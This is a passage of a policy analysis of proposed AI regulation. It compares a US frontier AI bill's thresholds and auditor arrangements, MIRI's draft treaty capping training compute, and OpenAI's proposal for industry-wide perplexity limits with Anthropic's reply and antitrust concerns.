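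The July bill let a new under secretary of commerce raise the thresholds but not lower them. This limit is hard to reconcile with the bill's instruction to set each threshold where it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. The official could exempt a start-up with a harmless model, but covering a small dangerous one would require a new act of Congress. Companies that wanted to escape the law could therefore lobby the under secretary, while people who wanted it to cover more models would have to persuade both chambers.

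The bill did require the official to review the thresholds at least every two years, publish the reasons for each decision and consult the public before changing a regulation. Chip exporters have no such right to be heard before a rule takes effect.

### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

The July bill provided for two kinds of outside check. In the first, an annual audit would establish whether a large developer had followed its own safety framework. The government would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, but each developer would choose its own risk thresholds, so a company could pass the audit by following a lax framework. In the second, verification organisations would judge whether the very largest developers' safeguards were good enough.

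The statute required only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and it set no numerical threshold. Each organisation applying for a licence would propose its own tests and methods, and the under secretary would decide whether they were adequate. Private bodies would thus gain part of the power to write the standard, and the developer would choose among those bodies.

A company could not make an auditor's fee depend on the result, and neither could hold a financial stake in the other. Anthropic's draft contained a similar rule on payment. Such a rule prevents bribes, but a company can still switch to a more agreeable auditor the next year. There are only about five frontier laboratories, so an auditor might have two clients and lose half its income by offending one.

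The July text had some stronger safeguards. A verifier had to send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so that the company could not ask for changes first. It also had to record any limits on its access. It could lose its licence if a model it had approved proved unsafe, unless it had warned of the problem and the company had ignored the advice. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes this kind of verification, favours a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes" (Capitol Releases). But these outcomes are rare disasters. A strict verifier would lose clients straight away, while a lenient one might collect fees for ten years before anyone could tell.

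Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that how auditors are paid matters a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors in the second group were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, and measuring smoke is easier than judging an AI model. Congress could still copy the design cheaply by having the Commerce Department collect the fees and assign the verifiers. Scientists who submit pathogen proposals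 to the new federal review body will not choose their reviewer either.

The alternative is for the government to do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology thought that, with so few laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. Schiff wrote in September that one of the most promising ideas was to put "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*), though the proposal to place government evaluators there comes from the SAFE AI draft. Public employees don't need the company's repeat business, but they may want a job there later, and an evaluator who works beside the engineers for years may come to share their views. Public employees would also be subject to political pressure, which a private verifier with several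 clients might resist better.

### Open-weight models and universities

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The July bill counted publication as a release and did not ban it. The bill's compute total for a model included the original training run and later modifications, but its definitions did not settle whether someone modifying another developer's model had to count the original run. Suppose a university downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses a thousandth as much compute to adapt it. If the original compute counts, the university has trained a frontier model and must publish a risk report before sharing its version. If only its own compute counts, it falls far below the threshold. The bill contained no exemption for universities or nonprofits. The choice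 between these readings would matter far more to academic researchers than the 10^26 threshold itself, because few of them could afford to use that much compute training a model from scratch.

An approval requirement like the MONITOR Act's would burden developers of open-weight models the most. A regulator cannot recall downloaded copies, so it has good reason to demand more evidence before an open release. This caution would favour companies that sell access to their models over those that give them away, as LeCun feared in 2023, even if no company had asked for it.

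Academics also need access to closed models to study them. The July bill gave auditors and verifiers a right to access a company's records and systems. Its definition of release excluded sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation, so a company could let a university test a model without triggering the reporting duties, but the bill left that decision to the company.

### Licensing compared with withholding funds

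In pathogen research the government acts mainly as a funder. NIH can turn down an experiment because nobody has a right to a grant, and the scientist may look for private money instead. Frontier AI developers already have private money, so withholding grants would hardly affect them. Congress would have to forbid the release of a model, and a company can demand legal authority, reasons and a hearing before the government stops it from using its own product. The FRONTIER bill therefore spelled out procedures that the pathogen policies lack.

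The two arrangements also differ in timing. A funder reads a proposal before the experiment begins and can ask for a safer design while changing the design costs little. A regulator who licenses releases sees a model after the company has spent the money, when refusal is most expensive and the pressure to approve is greatest. Under the SAFE AI draft, the government would see a model earlier, before the company uses it internally, and the draft's limits on growth could apply during development.

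Unlike NIH, the Commerce Department would not fund the work it judged. But it is responsible for promoting American industry, so it would not be a neutral judge of leading American companies. Its mistakes would also have wider effects than NIH's, because a developer refused a federal license would lose the whole American market.

Refusing to license open weights would forbid the developer to publish them, whereas refusing to fund an experiment leaves the scientist free to publish what is already known. The developer could argue, as Bernstein did about his source code, that the government was restraining speech. The government would have a better answer than it had in the 1990s, because weights are long lists of numbers that nobody reads to learn an idea. But a licensing law without clear criteria, deadlines and prompt court review would invite the objections the appeals judges raised in Bernstein's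 case.

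## Proposed treaties and company agreements to limit AI training

A licensing law in one country does not bind developers elsewhere, so some researchers have drafted treaties that would cap training compute worldwide. In November 2026, OpenAI suggested that the leading companies agree on a limit themselves.

The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its researchers think that AI far smarter than people, built with present methods, would probably end in catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present the text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* as an example for governments to negotiate from. They concede that no government is ready to adopt it. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) condenses the draft. An older proposal, *An international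 treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would also ban training above a compute threshold, but it leaves the agency that would enforce the ban to later negotiations.

### What the MIRI draft restricts

The draft sets its limits in FLOP:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
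| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

Scher and colleagues propose a prohibition on training runs that starts at 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER bill. It would have made DeepSeek's V3 illegal, which used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They chose a low cap because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, and because better methods produce more capable models with the same compute. A technical body could authorise larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

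To enforce these limits, governments would register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which are Nvidia chips released in 2022. They would have 120 days to find the clusters and send the technical body a list of locations and serial numbers, and would update the list every 90 days. Moving a registered chip would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval. Large data centres could remain privately owned but would be monitored continuously. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored data centre and use them remotely.

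Finding the chips would be hard. The drafters expect intelligence services to spot data centres with 10,000 or more H100s, but think that finding sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Smugglers already get restricted chips into China, so some owners would presumably hide theirs.

### Sixteen chips

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that speed, sixteen chips perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. They reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^24 FLOP in about five years. Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50 percent utilisation and lower-precision arithmetic, which the chip does twice as fast.

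Someone with 16 chips would not have to register them, but would break the agreement by training one model on them for a month without reporting it. The drafters accept this gap because models of that size have so far appeared harmless, and because a prohibited run on 16 chips would take years.

Registration depends on the chips people own, regardless of how they use them. A university department with two eight-chip servers has 16 H100s, the most it can own without registering. Adding a third server, which would have cost about $250,000 in 2025, brings all 24 chips under international monitoring, even if the department uses them only to study proteins. Faster chips count for more, so if each is worth three H100s, nobody can keep more than five unregistered. The American export rule on rented chips, by contrast, begins at about 47 times the capacity of 16 H100s. Few hobbyists would have to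 register under the draft, but many universities and small companies would.

The chip limit would also become less effective if training methods kept improving. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, 16 chips could achieve in 18 days what takes 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP today, close to the prohibited amount.

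### Limits on research

For that reason the draft also restricts research on making general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, on spreading a training run across scattered chips, and on designing better AI chips. An office of the technical body would divide this work into controlled research, which governments must monitor, and prohibited research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Work on particular applications would remain unrestricted unless it advanced general abilities. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in any member country and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

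The drafters cite the Invention Secrecy Act, the arms-export rules on cryptography and Asilomar as precedents. All three restricted research, but the first two gave the people they restricted little chance to object. A treaty can't override the First Amendment, so an American researcher who wanted to publish a better training method could bring much the same case as Bernstein brought against the cryptography rules. Asilomar is a better precedent for getting researchers' consent than for enforcing limits, because the biologists there agreed to their own restrictions.

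### Two vetoes

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. It could act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. The body's director could change a compute threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The agreement's strongest tool is the inspection of suspected sites. Any member country could request an inspection, which would begin within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council's two members, the United States and China, would decide by consensus, so each could block inspections on its own territory. A country outside the council, such as Brazil, could not, and would only have a say in who the inspectors were. The United States and China would also watch each other with satellites and spies, so neither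 would depend entirely on the other's cooperation.

Inspectors would have a great deal of power over ordinary work. A Brazilian company that wanted to train a model with 3 × 10^22 FLOP would need signatures from both an American and a Chinese inspector, and either could refuse or demand changes. Both inspectors would represent countries whose companies might compete with the applicant.

Countries with chip factories would get less authority than their importance suggests. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands, the home of ASML, would have a guaranteed seat on the council, although the council could add members. Taiwan would not be a party to the treaty, but would accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it does for its nuclear plants. Sales of chipmaking machines, even between member countries, would need the council's consensus, so China could stop ASML from equipping a factory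 in Arizona, and the United States could stop it from equipping one in Shanghai. A country that hosted many chips would still have some leverage, because it could threaten to withdraw and restart training on them.

The Wassenaar members apply their shared export lists through their own laws. The MIRI draft goes much further because foreign officials would decide what a private laboratory could do on its own premises.

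### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The drafters often cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. It lets the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons for now, while all the others promise never to acquire any and accept inspections. India refused to join, calling the treaty discriminatory.

Defenders reply that the bargain also serves countries without nuclear weapons, because their neighbours give up the bomb too, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five weapon states promised to negotiate towards disarmament. They also argue that more countries would probably have armed themselves without the treaty. Critics answer that the promise to disarm has no deadline and that the five states still have their weapons more than half a century later. Scher and colleagues credit the treaty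 with limiting the number of nuclear states, but note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired weapons anyway.

The MIRI draft is fairer than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect, because the United States and China would have to obey the same training cap as everyone else. Its governance is less fair. The drafters say they modelled the Executive Council on the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 members and none has a veto.

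The draft would also favor companies that already own large models, though it does not name them as a group. A company that had trained a 10^26 FLOP model before the agreement could keep running and selling it, while a newcomer could use at most 1 percent as much compute to build a rival. A weak competitor can usually hope to overtake a strong one with its next model, but the cap would prevent this. Open-weight models would soften the effect, since anyone may already have downloaded them. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, many of them open.

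There is no sign that AI companies shaped the draft to protect themselves, so the advantage would be incidental. The companies would also lose their main business, which is building better models. The exemption for old models is harder to defend now than when MIRI wrote it. In August 2025 the drafters thought that existing models could do little to advance AI research. They warned that once models could do more, an agreement would also have to control how people used them, which would be more invasive. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* now describes AI systems as having begun to automate their own development. If governments adopted the 2025 text unchanged, the owners of today's best models could use them for research that the agreement forbids, and inspectors would have trouble noticing.

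### What inspectors see, and who can object

Inspectors can't confirm from outside that a data centre is obeying the rules. Power and heat readings give some clues, but a prohibited training run may look much like permitted work. The draft therefore lets the technical body repeat a sample of the declared work to check that the description was true, and gives it access to all the code and data for a monitored run, which are also a company's most valuable secrets.

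To protect the data, the draft treaty requires a log of who looks at it and forbids inspectors to take storage devices away. Military and intelligence data centres could get less intrusive checks, which the drafters admit other countries might think unfair. The technical body would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments, but the draft gives no other member the same right. The articles on registration, inspections and disputes do not require the body to publish anything.

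Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, examine its internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the conclusions, but they know where evidence is missing. A treaty body could disclose its own redactions in the same way with little extra work.

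A government that disputed a finding could demand an explanation from the country it suspected, which would have five days to reply. After that, it could appeal only to the Executive Council. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the drafters' model, encourages members to refer disputes to the International Court of Justice where appropriate, but the MIRI article on disputes contains no reference to a court. A company or university could complain only through its government. If an American inspector refused a Brazilian company's training run, Brazil would have to appeal to a council on which the United States had a veto.

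### The argument that racing concentrates power too

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse powers to track researchers and centralise chips, but argue that the present course is worse. They think a private company will probably build superintelligence first, with little public oversight. If the company can control it, perhaps one to ten people will hold unrivalled economic and military power. They argue that a treaty would at least give countries time to decide who should govern such a system.

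Whether this is right depends largely on how far ahead the winner would be. If AI can speed up its own development, a lead of a few months might grow until nobody could catch up. If rivals stay close behind, several companies will have similar systems and none will dominate. The drafters estimated that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, which suggests a close race in 2025. But they also think AI may come to do its own research and far surpass people within months or a few years, in which case even a six-month lead could be decisive.

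The two dangers also differ in kind, because the council's members would have the power to forbid research, while the winner of a race might be able to act without anyone's permission. But the winner's power is a forecast, and the draft would certainly give two governments vetoes over research everywhere. People who expect superintelligence in three years therefore have a much stronger reason to accept those vetoes than people who think it is decades away.

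### A limit agreed among companies

OpenAI's proposal would not need a treaty. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on developers to adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone.

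Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50 percent would have a perplexity of 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 0.69 when perplexity is 2.

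OpenAI measures its models' loss on private code excluded from their training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when the company's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1 over the same period. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects more transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70.

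On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes each limit. They argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and said OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

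Whoever sets the limit may have to work quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the old rate, a company would take almost three years to reduce its loss from 0.76 to 0.70. At the new rate, it would take less than five months. The acceleration may be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that it is, but notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text.

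### Whose yardstick?

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with his company's figures and an offer to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which are summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards it for good results. A company can change its loss figure by changing how it trains or tests the model. A cap on loss would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

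Kaplan supported the first point by comparing OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's own index of capability:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Such a rule would favour companies good at reinforcement learning over those good at pretraining.

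A limit on average loss per token also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 600. One splits the page into 750 tokens, for an average loss of 0.80, and the other into 900, for an average of 0.67. A limit of 0.70 would stop only the second. This matters in practice because Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this problem. But each company also tests its models on its own code, and some code is easier to predict, so Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare only how fast the companies' losses fall.

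OpenAI has tracked its measure privately since at least 2019, so it knows better than its rivals how a given limit would affect it. That doesn't make the proposal self-serving, because publishing the figures showed competitors where OpenAI stood, and a fixed ceiling, unlike the growth limits in the SAFE AI draft, would hurt the leader most. If the limit were 0.75, a company at 0.76 could barely improve, while one at 0.85 could close most of the gap. Kaplan's objections are sound, but they rely on an index that belongs to Anthropic, so switching to it would still mean using a measure owned by an AI company.

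Outside evaluators could solve part of this problem by running the same test on every company's models. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and proposes publishing how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee its agents and how the company divides its compute. Congress could demand similar figures. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Rep. George Whitesides' office, describes a bill that would let federal evaluators ask developers for internal data on AI-driven research. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to make slowing down possible.

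### When rivals agree to slow down

OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, says that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Competition law rests on a similar idea. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts are especially hostile to agreements between rivals to limit output. European law has a similar rule. OpenAI was free to pause by itself in September, but the legal risk begins when a company pauses because its competitors have promised to do the same.

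Good intentions do not excuse an agreement that restricts competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, and said such arguments belonged before Congress. Regulators have also acted against agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaner diesel engines. AI developers would differ from these carmakers in holding back technology they consider dangerous, rather than technology that would have protected the public. Still, an official might find it hard to tell whether companies had agreed to a limit for safety or to avoid spending billions on competing with each other.

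The companies could reduce the antitrust risk by agreeing only on safety tests, which courts treat more leniently than limits on output, and letting each developer decide when to stop. Kaplan describes the proposal in roughly these terms, saying laboratories would use the measure "individually". But a limit that each company may ignore does little to reassure the others. The companies could also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object, or ask Congress for an exemption. Either request would give the government power over whether the agreement goes ahead.

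A private agreement to limit training would not bind a newcomer, who could keep training while the signatories waited. The signatories would therefore have good reason to ask Congress to make the limit law. That would remove the competition-law problem and hold the newcomer to a limit that the established companies had chosen.
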